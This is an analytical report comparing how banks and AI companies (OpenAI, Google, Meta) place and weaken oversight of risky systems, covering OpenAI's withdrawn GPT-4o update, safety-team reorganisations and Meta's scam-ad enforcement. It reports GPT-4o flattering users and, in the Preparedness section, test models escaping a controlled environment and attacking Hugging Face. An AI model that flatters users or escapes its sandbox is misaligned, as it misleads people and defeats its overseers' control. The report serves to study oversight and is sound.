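The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update reached a very large number of people in only a few days.

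OpenAI responded much better than any of the four banks did. This was partly because it had an older version ready, so it could withdraw the update while keeping ChatGPT online and losing little revenue. The fault was also easy to see once enough people were using the model. The episode shows that OpenAI can act quickly under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the only remedy were to withdraw a profitable product for a month.

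A slower harm would be harder for this process to catch. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might enjoy a flattering chatbot and give it a thumbs-up every day for weeks while becoming more dependent on it, and two days of monitoring would not detect that.

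OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be minor. Commonwealth Bank had the same difficulty with a transaction code that hardly looked like a change in risk.

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (confidently inventing facts) and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Under the new rule, a tester who has a serious concern but no measurements to support it has some formal backing. How much depends on who decides whether the concern is serious enough, and OpenAI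 did not assign that decision to anyone in particular when it made the promise.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 followed several earlier changes. In September 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. By February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left that summer.

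The July change affected far more of the company's safety work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice-president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models do what people intend), became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

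Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster and leaving less time between releases, which put more demands on safety staff. This is a good argument, because a separate safety team that first sees a model shortly before release can do little except approve or delay it, whereas a team that works alongside the researchers can find a fault while it is still easy to fix. In the GPT-4o case, which supports this argument, OpenAI had relevant safety research that never reached the people reviewing the update.

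The drawback is that one executive now has to represent both sides. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, traces the reporting line from the safety teams to Glaese and from her to Chen, and treats that structure as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left. Suppose Jain's staff want three more weeks to test a model that Glaese's researchers have finished. Glaese can settle the matter quickly, perhaps sensibly, without anyone above her learning of the disagreement. If safety and research were separate departments, an unresolved disagreement would have to go to someone more senior.

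Ina Drew had a similar role at JPMorgan, overseeing both profits and risk limits. The comparison is unfair to Glaese in some ways, because she doesn't run a business and she came to the job from alignment work. Credit Suisse also put a salesman in charge of a risk team, and OpenAI did nothing like that.

Heidecke was one of several people to leave. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal left in July and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Executives outside safety also left around then, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, as the company prepared to go public. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. Even so, experience matters in this work, and Credit Suisse's risk team had suffered from losing experienced staff.

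### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and worked on ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Days before the reported decision, according to CTech, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

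OpenAI denied the report. It told journalists that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its original article, apologised, and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Constantin (2026) also added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team* and conceded that her publication should have asked for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

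The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest.

| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets relay it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it in late July | Yes |
| Who handles each kind of risk? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Research leaders, divided by subject |
| Whom do they report to? | OpenAI had not yet named the executive | Saachi Jain, the head of safety |

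Engadget, Constantin and CTech all relied on the Financial Times for the story, so they don't count as independent confirmation. OpenAI knows its own structure but had an obvious interest in denying the story shortly before selling shares. A company can also keep a team's name after its members have stopped working together.

Having someone who still looks at all the risks together matters more than whether the team formally exists. Constantin complained in the original article that no single team now saw all the risks. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, since the subject leads all report to one person, Jain. But Jain also runs the rest of the safety organisation, whereas a head of preparedness could concentrate on catastrophic risks.

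The attack on Hugging Face shows why that might matter. The cybersecurity lead would naturally study how the models broke into another company's systems. Somebody also has to ask why the models left their test environment, and that might fall to the self-improvement lead, to alignment researchers or to the people who built the environment. Each could reasonably assume that another was handling it, which would leave a gap like those at Commonwealth Bank. But naming one person for each subject can make responsibility clearer than it was in a larger team.

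The reported motive for the change supports the worry about commercial pressure more than the new structure does. According to Engadget, OpenAI said it was streamlining before the share sale, after Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. That instruction was general, and OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, in the same period. It would be troubling if Altman saw this team's work on catastrophic risk as a side quest, but the instruction doesn't show whether he did.

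### Google moves its responsibility staff to global affairs

Google's reorganisation moved safety staff further from the people who build its models. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave early September as the planned date.

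These staff test whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and study how chatbots affect users psychologically. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says some of them told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the teams behind Gemini, Google's flagship model, were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that staff feared they would become worse at detecting threats.

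Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. This is an advantage for a company that puts the same model into a search engine, a phone and an office suite. If each product has its own safety group, a fault that one group finds may never reach the others.

But Google had argued almost the opposite two years earlier. In April 2024 it moved responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google moved other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety group at the same time, and said the changes would make accountability clearer. Both arguments are sound, because reviewers near the builders learn about problems early, while reviewers in a central department can compare products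 and depend less on the builders' goodwill. Google has changed which advantage it emphasizes, and may have changed which one it values more.

Google had already moved one oversight team into global affairs. In 2022 its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, joined that division's compliance unit. Google said this would centralise governance across its products. Some members feared that their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. By January 2024 Google was restructuring that team too. The article records the staff's fears but gives no evidence that their findings changed.

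Staying in DeepMind would not have guaranteed independence either. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, was stepping down as chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is also Google's chief AI architect, was taking over, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. A safety team that reports to the person responsible for making Gemini succeed also has a conflict of interest.

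The change of management may also be smaller than it sounds. DeepMind already had a vice-president for global affairs, Tom Lue, whose role covers its legal, public policy and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. At least some safety staff already worked under an executive with policy duties, so leaving the laboratory would be a bigger change for them than working beside lobbyists.

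### Research and policy are not revenue units

Neither company moved its safety staff into a unit that sells anything. These reorganisations count against the claim that oversight drifts to the teams that earn the money, unlike Meta's 2025 decision to let product teams take over much of its risk review.

They may still weaken the independent check. A research division exists to produce models, and its leaders do badly if the models don't ship, even though the division doesn't collect subscriptions itself. Schuett places research in the first line, so under his classification OpenAI moved its safety teams into that line, or further into it. That would be acceptable under the banks' doctrine as long as somebody outside research also checked the models.

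Google's move is harder to judge. Schuett places purely advisory compliance staff in the second line, so a central department could be a better home for reviewers than the laboratory whose work they review. But a lobbying department has to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. Suppose a tester finds, a week before a release, that a Gemini model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The head of global affairs might take the finding straight to Google's chief executive, because a scandal would badly damage the company's standing with regulators, but might also prefer that nobody put it in writing.

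The GPT-4o decision supports the original worry better than either reorganisation does. No team changed managers, but OpenAI gave user approval, which a consumer product needs to make money, more weight than its testers' doubts. A company can base its decisions on commercial evidence no matter where its safety staff report.

The new reporting lines leave open who can order a stop, who can see the data and who sets pay.

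| | What would show a loss of independence | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Safety leaders can advise against a release but cannot hold it | Promised in 2025 to block releases over bad behaviour. It is not publicly clear whether Jain could insist if Glaese or Chen disagreed. | Says experts review every AI launch. It is not publicly clear whether the staff who are moving can veto one. |
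| Data access | Safety staff must ask the builders for models, logs or test results | Joining research probably improves access. | Staff expect to see less of the Gemini teams' work. They reportedly keep their computing resources. |
| Pay and promotion | Bonuses or reviews depend on release dates or user growth | Safety teams now answer to a research executive. Their bonus criteria are not public. | Staff would answer to a policy department. Their bonus criteria are not public. |

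Google's claim about launch reviews comes from its own annual account of its AI work, Google (2026). Reviewing a model before launch is useful, but the power to withdraw one that millions of people already use is different, and harder to exercise because customers have by then built habits or businesses around it. We would learn more from knowing how often safety staff at either company had asked for a delay or a withdrawal, and how often they got one.

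The detail about computing resources comes from Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a brief summary that is a weaker source than the newspaper reports. It also says that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind, so the laboratory would not lose all its safety staff. The departing staff can use the computing power to test a finished model, but they still need the Gemini team to tell them which abilities it plans to add, and if they hear late, they have less time to design tests. Credit Suisse's risk officers depended on the business for information in much the same way. Outside assessors now have some access at OpenAI as well, but that does not change whom the company's own safety staff answer to.

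Pay is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Moving a team changes who writes its performance reviews, but may not change a larger incentive, which is share ownership. A safety researcher who holds shares gains from a successful launch whether the team reports to research, policy or the chief executive, and the gain could be especially large just before the company sells shares to the public. The banks' risk officers often owned shares in their employers too, so a separate reporting line never removed this incentive completely.

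## Meta, 2025: product teams take over risk review

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, went further than OpenAI and Google by letting product teams make more of the decisions about risk. Its reviewers usually checked changes before launch, but many were updates to apps that billions of people already used, so the reviewers were also overseeing live systems.

Later that year, leaked documents showed how a different part of Meta handled fraudulent advertising. They also gave dollar figures for how much revenue the company was prepared to give up to reduce the fraud.

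### The reviews that a regulator required

Meta's review process grew out of a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of misleading users about how much control they had over their data. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted the new rules set out in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

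Before launching any new or modified product, Meta must review the risks to users' privacy and record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the risk is material, as with a product for children or one that uses health data, Meta must also write a longer statement that lists any known safeguards it decided not to use and explains why. The chief executive and an outside assessor receive a report on these reviews every quarter.

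The order also protects some of the people involved. A committee of independent directors must approve the company's privacy compliance officers, and management cannot remove them without a majority vote of the committee. The assessor examines the privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say, and meets the committee without managers present.

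But the clause requiring a review before each launch doesn't specify who must carry it out. The FTC's summary lists reviews among the duties of compliance officers and other senior staff, which leaves a lot of room to delegate. The order also covers only privacy, so it didn't apply to Meta's "integrity" reviews, which dealt with problems such as violent content and falsehoods.

### From expert approval to a questionnaire

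Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* for 2024 describes the old procedure. The new one is known mainly from internal documents that NPR, the American public radio network, obtained in May 2025. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

| Step | Old procedure | New procedure, in most cases |
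|---|---|---|
| Describe the project | Staff gather information and fill in standard forms. | The product team answers a questionnaire. |
| Identify the risks | Privacy experts from several departments assess the project. | An AI-driven system gives an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. |
| Set conditions | The experts decide what the team must change before launch. | The system selects requirements, many of which people wrote in advance. |
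| Check the safeguards | A technical review verifies that the team built what it had agreed to build. | The product team confirms that it has met the requirements, and software also checks for compliance. |
| Settle a disagreement | The dispute goes to product and policy leaders, and finally to the chief executive. | The product team has the final say. |

The last row matters most for stop authority. It comes from an internal post described in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*, Huang's article in the technology publication The Information. According to the post, product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product, while privacy teams would have less power to delay it. EMARKETER dates the article to February 2025, three months before NPR's report. This change is separate from automating the paperwork, which Meta could have done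 while leaving the experts their power to delay a launch.

Michel Protti, who headed Meta's privacy programme as chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams". The FTC order makes whoever holds that job a compliance officer protected from dismissal by management, but it did not stop the company from giving product teams more power over privacy.

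### Who can still ask for a human

According to NPR's documents, people would still review projects that involved new risks or on which the product team wanted more feedback. But human review would no longer be automatic, and the product team would decide whether to request it.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called some of NPR's reporting an unfortunate mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules and the software applies them. If the software flags an issue, or its rules don't cover something, the project goes to a person.

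The two accounts are fairly consistent, because the software has to rely largely on what the product team enters. Suppose a team changes Instagram so that its recommendations depend more on how long people look at each post. On the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers that the change collects no new data. Perhaps nobody thinks to ask whether teenagers with eating disorders will now see more videos about dieting. An experienced reviewer might have raised this, but it is not publicly clear whether a privacy expert can still choose to review a project that both the team and the software have approved.

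Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. NPR's documents showed the company considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Although these subjects don't sound low-risk, they can include routine decisions. Sherman gave the example of rules for deleting users' data, which a company can reasonably write once and apply to every product.

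The number of reviews also supports Meta's case. The company reviewed about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month according to its *Privacy progress update* for 2023, and 1,400 a month a year later. A more recent edition gives 1,800, or more than 80 every working day. Experts who have to approve that many changes will probably approve some without enough scrutiny, much as Commonwealth Bank's risk staff were too busy to review every change properly. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that Meta would need more AI to be both fast and careful, and people to check the systems.

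Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, worried more about the product teams. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Some earlier self-assessments, he said, had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". NPR reported that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta calls privacy a core part of engineers' performance evaluations, which gives the teams some reason to take it seriously, but they still judge their own work.

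In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Protti explained the cuts by saying that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable", according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), he wrote that AI usually did a first pass while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on the hardest cases. He wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He called the benefits clear but gave no error rate for the old or new reviews, so readers cannot tell from his account whether the new ones miss more risks.

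The more recent progress update describes Meta's "entire company acting as the first line of defence", with compliance experts providing guidance. This fits the banks' view of who should own a risk, but guidance is a weaker check than the approval product teams used to need. The update no longer mentions taking disputes to the chief executive, although Meta may have kept that step without describing it. Internal audit, the directors' committee and the outside assessor all remain, but they check whether the programme works rather than decide whether a particular product update should go ahead.

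The change may affect people in the European Union less. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU.

### What the advertising documents showed

In November 2025 Reuters began publishing articles based on internal Meta documents about scam advertising. The articles later won a Pulitzer Prize, and their full text is in Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view" and responded to each of the main figures.

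| What the documents say | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Meta later found that the true figure was lower but declined to give it. |
| Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other likely scammers more for ads. | The higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and so, slightly, did advertising revenue. |
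| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. | The figure came from a revenue projection and was "not a hard limit". |

The $16 billion includes illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. A separate document puts annual revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

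### What a 95% threshold leaves running

Suppose Meta's systems correctly rate each of 1,000 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudulent. About 800 are frauds and 200 are honest. All of them stay, because the company bans an advertiser only when the rating reaches 95%.

Banning all 1,000 would also do harm, because 200 honest businesses would lose their advertising and some might depend on it. If bans are the only remedy, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. At 95% certainty, a group of 20 advertisers contains 19 frauds and one honest business. A company that refuses to ban below that level is acting as though wrongly banning one honest advertiser is at least as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones active. With an 80% threshold, it would be acting as though one wrongful ban is at least as bad as leaving four fraudulent advertisers active.

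Meta's other remedy was to charge higher prices, which its staff called "penalty bids". In the example, all 1,000 advertisers would have to bid more to win an auction for ad space. Some of the frauds would give up, but the 200 honest businesses would also pay the penalty, and Meta would earn more from each fraudulent ad it still sold. Stone reported a slight fall in revenue, which suggests that the policy was not simply a way to profit from fraud.

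Meta could also have required all 1,000 advertisers to prove who they were, which is much harder for a fraud than for an honest business. In its own tests, mandatory verification reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. According to the documents, verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost from advertisers Meta would then have to block, and the company decided to do it only where the law required it. Stone replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers already provided 70% of revenue.

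### A budget for enforcement

Unlike the 95% threshold, which depends on evidence about the advertiser, a revenue cap makes enforcement depend on how much the advertiser spends. Suppose investigators are certain that four networks of advertisers are fraudulent, and banning each would cost Meta $45 million over six months. Three bans would use up the $135 million allowance, so the fourth network would stay unless someone higher up approved a larger loss, even though the evidence against it is just as good. The cap also gives the team a reason to go after small frauds first, because banning them uses less of the allowance.

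According to the manager overseeing the work, the cap covered revenue from scam ads as well as from harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake. It therefore protected income from ads that Meta believed were fraudulent. A cap that covered only mistakes would be sensible, since it would discourage careless bans. Unlike a bank's risk limit, which restrains the business, Meta's cap restrained the safety team.

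Some evidence supports Stone's claim that the cap was flexible. Reuters reported that four fraudulent campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. If the team had to count all of that as lost, those four removals would have used up the six-month allowance in about two months. Either Meta enforced the cap loosely or it assumed other ads would replace much of the income.

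Other documents show that staff weighed revenue case by case. In May 2025 they found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had produced $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through accounts with special protection from automatic removal. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled the accounts, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

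Meta had shown it could do more. In the second half of 2024, a team focused on China cut the share of Chinese revenue from banned ads from 19% to 9%. According to a document, Meta then asked the team to pause after "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

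Staff also tried to change how the problem looked to outsiders. In Japan, they identified the terms people searched to find scams in Meta's public database of ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted suspicious results. Documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone replied that Meta also removed those ads from its platforms, so the searches did reduce fraud. But like JPMorgan's new risk model, they could improve the measurement much more than what it was supposed to measure.

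### Lawsuits since the reports

After the first Reuters article, two US senators asked the FTC and the SEC to investigate. In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scams, and the European Commission said it had formally asked the company how it managed the risk from scam ads. Santa Clara County in California filed a similar suit in May 2026. Three users who said they had lost money to cryptocurrency scams had also sued by September, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

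On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office) alleges that Meta's tools helped fraudsters design their ads and find vulnerable people. According to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026), the state wants penalties, repayment to consumers and a court order requiring Meta to deal with the ads. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said that in the past year it had removed more than 159 million scam ads and expanded advertiser verification. The state's case relies partly on the Reuters articles, so it does not independently confirm them.

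In one of the internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. It has lost or settled larger cases about other matters. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it had designed its platforms to addict children. On October 21 a judge ordered it to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). That case arose from the harvesting of Facebook data around the 2016 election, long before Meta changed its risk reviews, and the company expects to win on appeal.

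## Why oversight moves toward the business: what the cases share and what studies measured

Meta's documents state in dollars how much revenue its enforcement staff could give up. The other companies wrote down no such figure, but most of them also faced a choice between heeding a warning and protecting income or growth, and for a while they carried on despite the warning.

| Case | Who ran the monitoring | Who set the measures | Who could stop it | The signal | What happened to it |
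|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Risk staff attached to the trading unit | The unit's mathematician built the new risk model, and the bank's reviewers approved it | The head of the unit or the chief executive | Value at risk passed its limit | The bank raised the limit, then adopted a model that halved the figure |
| Wells Fargo, to 2016 | The branch network's own staff | The branch network's managers | The head of the network or the chief executive | Empty accounts and about 1,000 dismissals a year | A board committee asked for total dismissals and got a figure of 230 |
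| Commonwealth Bank, 2012 to 2015 | An automated process that nobody checked against the deposits | The staff who built the process | The retail business, which ran the machines | Large deposits with no matching report | Nobody noticed for almost three years |
| Credit Suisse, 2020 to 2021 | A risk unit in the business, and a central credit team that relied on its data | The central team set limits, and the business's risk unit proposed a milder test | The heads of the business, or the central team through a veto | Repeated limit breaches | Staff raised limits and negotiated with the client |
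| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI staff | OpenAI, partly through users' ratings | Unclear | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within about five days |
| Meta's scam ads, 2024 to 2025 | Enforcement teams | Meta, through a 95% threshold and a revenue allowance | The enforcement teams, within the allowance, which Meta calls flexible | An internal estimate, which Meta disputes, that 10% of revenue came from scams and banned goods | Meta planned to reduce the share over several years |

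The 2026 reorganisations at OpenAI and Google are missing because the public record does not show what happened to any particular warning after them.

Oversight drifted toward the business in only some of these cases. At JPMorgan, the trading unit built a model that a central group would normally have developed or overseen. Meta, in a separate change to its risk reviews, let product teams make decisions that experts used to make. Credit Suisse's in-business risk unit stayed where it was but lost experienced people and got a former salesman as its head. At Wells Fargo, oversight was already close to the business, because the branch network's risk officer had long reported to the network's head. Commonwealth Bank had nearly the opposite problem, because its risk staff were doing the business's work. OpenAI released its faulty update without moving anyone.

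A team's authority to stop an activity also only partly explains whether its oversight works. Credit Suisse's central credit team had a veto but spent months asking for more margin instead. More power would not have helped much unless the team's reasons for using it had also changed.

### Data and budgets

The most innocent reason the business ends up overseeing its own AI is that it knows the system best. AI adds to that advantage because a fault can start in one part of a system and show up in another. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) divide a live system into five layers, from the incoming data, through the model and any agent built on it, to the servers and the application that people use. They reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found none that covered monitoring of the whole system. A team that watches only the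 model in a recommendation system, for example, could see steady accuracy and miss that users are growing less satisfied. An outside team would need access to every layer, and the product team usually has more of that access already.

Budgets have the same effect. A launch has a deadline and a team, but afterwards the engineers tend to move to the next launch, while monitoring continues indefinitely and produces nothing to announce. JPMorgan's trading unit never automated the error-prone spreadsheets behind its new model. Credit Suisse's business side never funded a $150,000 software change that could have stopped Archegos's margin from shrinking.

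Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, two-thirds of whom worked in teams of ten or fewer. Seventy percent had run into problems with live systems. Respondents complained that monitoring tools were hard to set up, added to their workload and produced so many alerts that people got tired of them. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited in the same paper, found that most of the models in use went unmonitored. People who answer such surveys may not be typical of the industry. Still, if a company funds no one else to monitor a system, the system goes unmonitored unless the product team does the work.

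### What a pause costs, and to whom

Incentives can produce bad decisions even when everyone is honest. Suppose an AI system earns its business unit $2 million a week and has a 2% chance each week of causing $500 million of harm, which the company would have to pay for. The unit would bear 5% of that cost through lost bonuses and budget.

The unit's share of the harm is $25 million, so a 2% chance of harm each week costs it $0.5 million a week on average. It continues because its revenue is $2 million a week. The company's expected loss is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a week, so letting the unit decide costs the company $8 million a week after counting the revenue. The unit would break even if it bore 20% of the harm, which averages $2 million a week, and would stop if it bore more.

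With the same numbers, the company should stop the system once the weekly chance of harm passes 0.4%, because 0.4% of $500 million is $2 million. The unit stops only above 8%. If the chance is between 0.4% and 8%, the unit would keep the system running when the company should stop it, even if both agree on how dangerous it is.

| Weekly chance of harm | Company's expected weekly loss | Unit that bears 5% | Company as a whole | Checker who gets blame for harm and no credit for revenue |
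|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| 2% | $10 million | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| 10% | $50 million | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The last column shows the opposite error, a needless stop. At a weekly chance of 0.1%, stopping the system costs the company $1.5 million a week on average. But a checker with no stake in the revenue loses nothing by stopping it, and avoids a small chance of blame. Real checkers are less extreme because they want colleagues to keep listening to them, and some own shares. Still, a company that makes its checkers independent also needs a way to discourage needless stops.

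Making the unit bear 20% of the harm would mean charging it $100 million, nearly a year of the system's revenue. A manager can rarely lose much more than a bonus and a job. The comparison is also less even in practice than in the example, because the $2 million appears in a weekly report while the 2% is somebody's guess. And it is hard to tell afterwards whether a pause prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

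### Quiet periods and repeated exceptions

If the system has a 2% risk of causing harm each week, it has a 59% chance of getting through six months without harm and a 35% chance of getting through a year. By then the checkers may look like an expense that has produced no benefit.

Six months without harm may not be enough to show that a system is safe to keep running. Suppose a board starts out thinking that the weekly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. After 26 weeks without harm, it should be about 62% confident in the lower figure. The average risk would still be about 0.9% a week, more than twice the level at which the company should stop. Commonwealth Bank's staff drew a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence if, as one person told the inquiry, they had assumed the controls were fine because losses had been low.

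Limit breaches can have a similar effect when they are as common as they were at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse. If only one breach in a thousand leads to a serious loss, a manager who ignores all of them will be right 99.9% of the time. Each harmless breach makes the limit look less reasonable, and anyone who wants to enforce it has to explain why this breach is different. Some limits really are too tight, and the company should change those openly, because a limit that everyone ignores gives no warning of a dangerous breach.

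### What happens to bad news

Inquiries can show that particular people played down a problem, while studies of many loans and banks can show how common this is and what makes it better or worse.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina. The bank's loan officers recommended how much to lend to each firm and also rated its risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5. These two jobs conflicted because a worse rating could suggest that the officer had lent badly. The bank's policy was to give each firm a new officer after about three years, so officers could anticipate the change.

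The data covered 100 officers and 1,248 firms. Most of the firms also borrowed elsewhere, so the researchers could compare each officer's ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firm in a public credit register. Over the first two years with a firm, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. A year later, when a successor was about to read the file, their default rates differed by 28 percentage points.

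Two checks by Hertzberg and colleagues make this fairly convincing. A computer also rated each firm from its accounts and repayment record, and its ratings showed no such pattern. Officers also became more candid in the third year about firms that the bank did not then reassign, so the prospect of a successor seems to have been enough. The officers' careers suggest they had reason to report bad news before a successor did. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but the reduction was two to four times greater if a successor exposed the bad news. New officers who reported it within six months faced no penalty.

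These loans were already running, which makes this the bank study closest to post-deployment oversight. A product manager who expects to hand over the system next spring has a similar reason to write down its faults now. But Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found that rotation can hurt performance. They argue that managers who cannot verify information cannot tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one, so both officers may slack off. Commonwealth Bank's executives had similar difficulty assigning blame for the missing reports.

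Whole banks also seem to understate their risk in the figures they give regulators. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected value-at-risk figures from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. Regulators use these figures to set how much capital a bank must hold against its trading. A lower figure therefore saves the bank money, which matters most when it is short of capital.

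If a bank's value at risk at 99% confidence is accurate, losses should exceed it on one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 times a quarter, however risky the bank is. Across 497 quarterly observations, losses exceeded it an average of 0.54 times a quarter. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more of these excess losses in the next quarter, which is more than twice the average.

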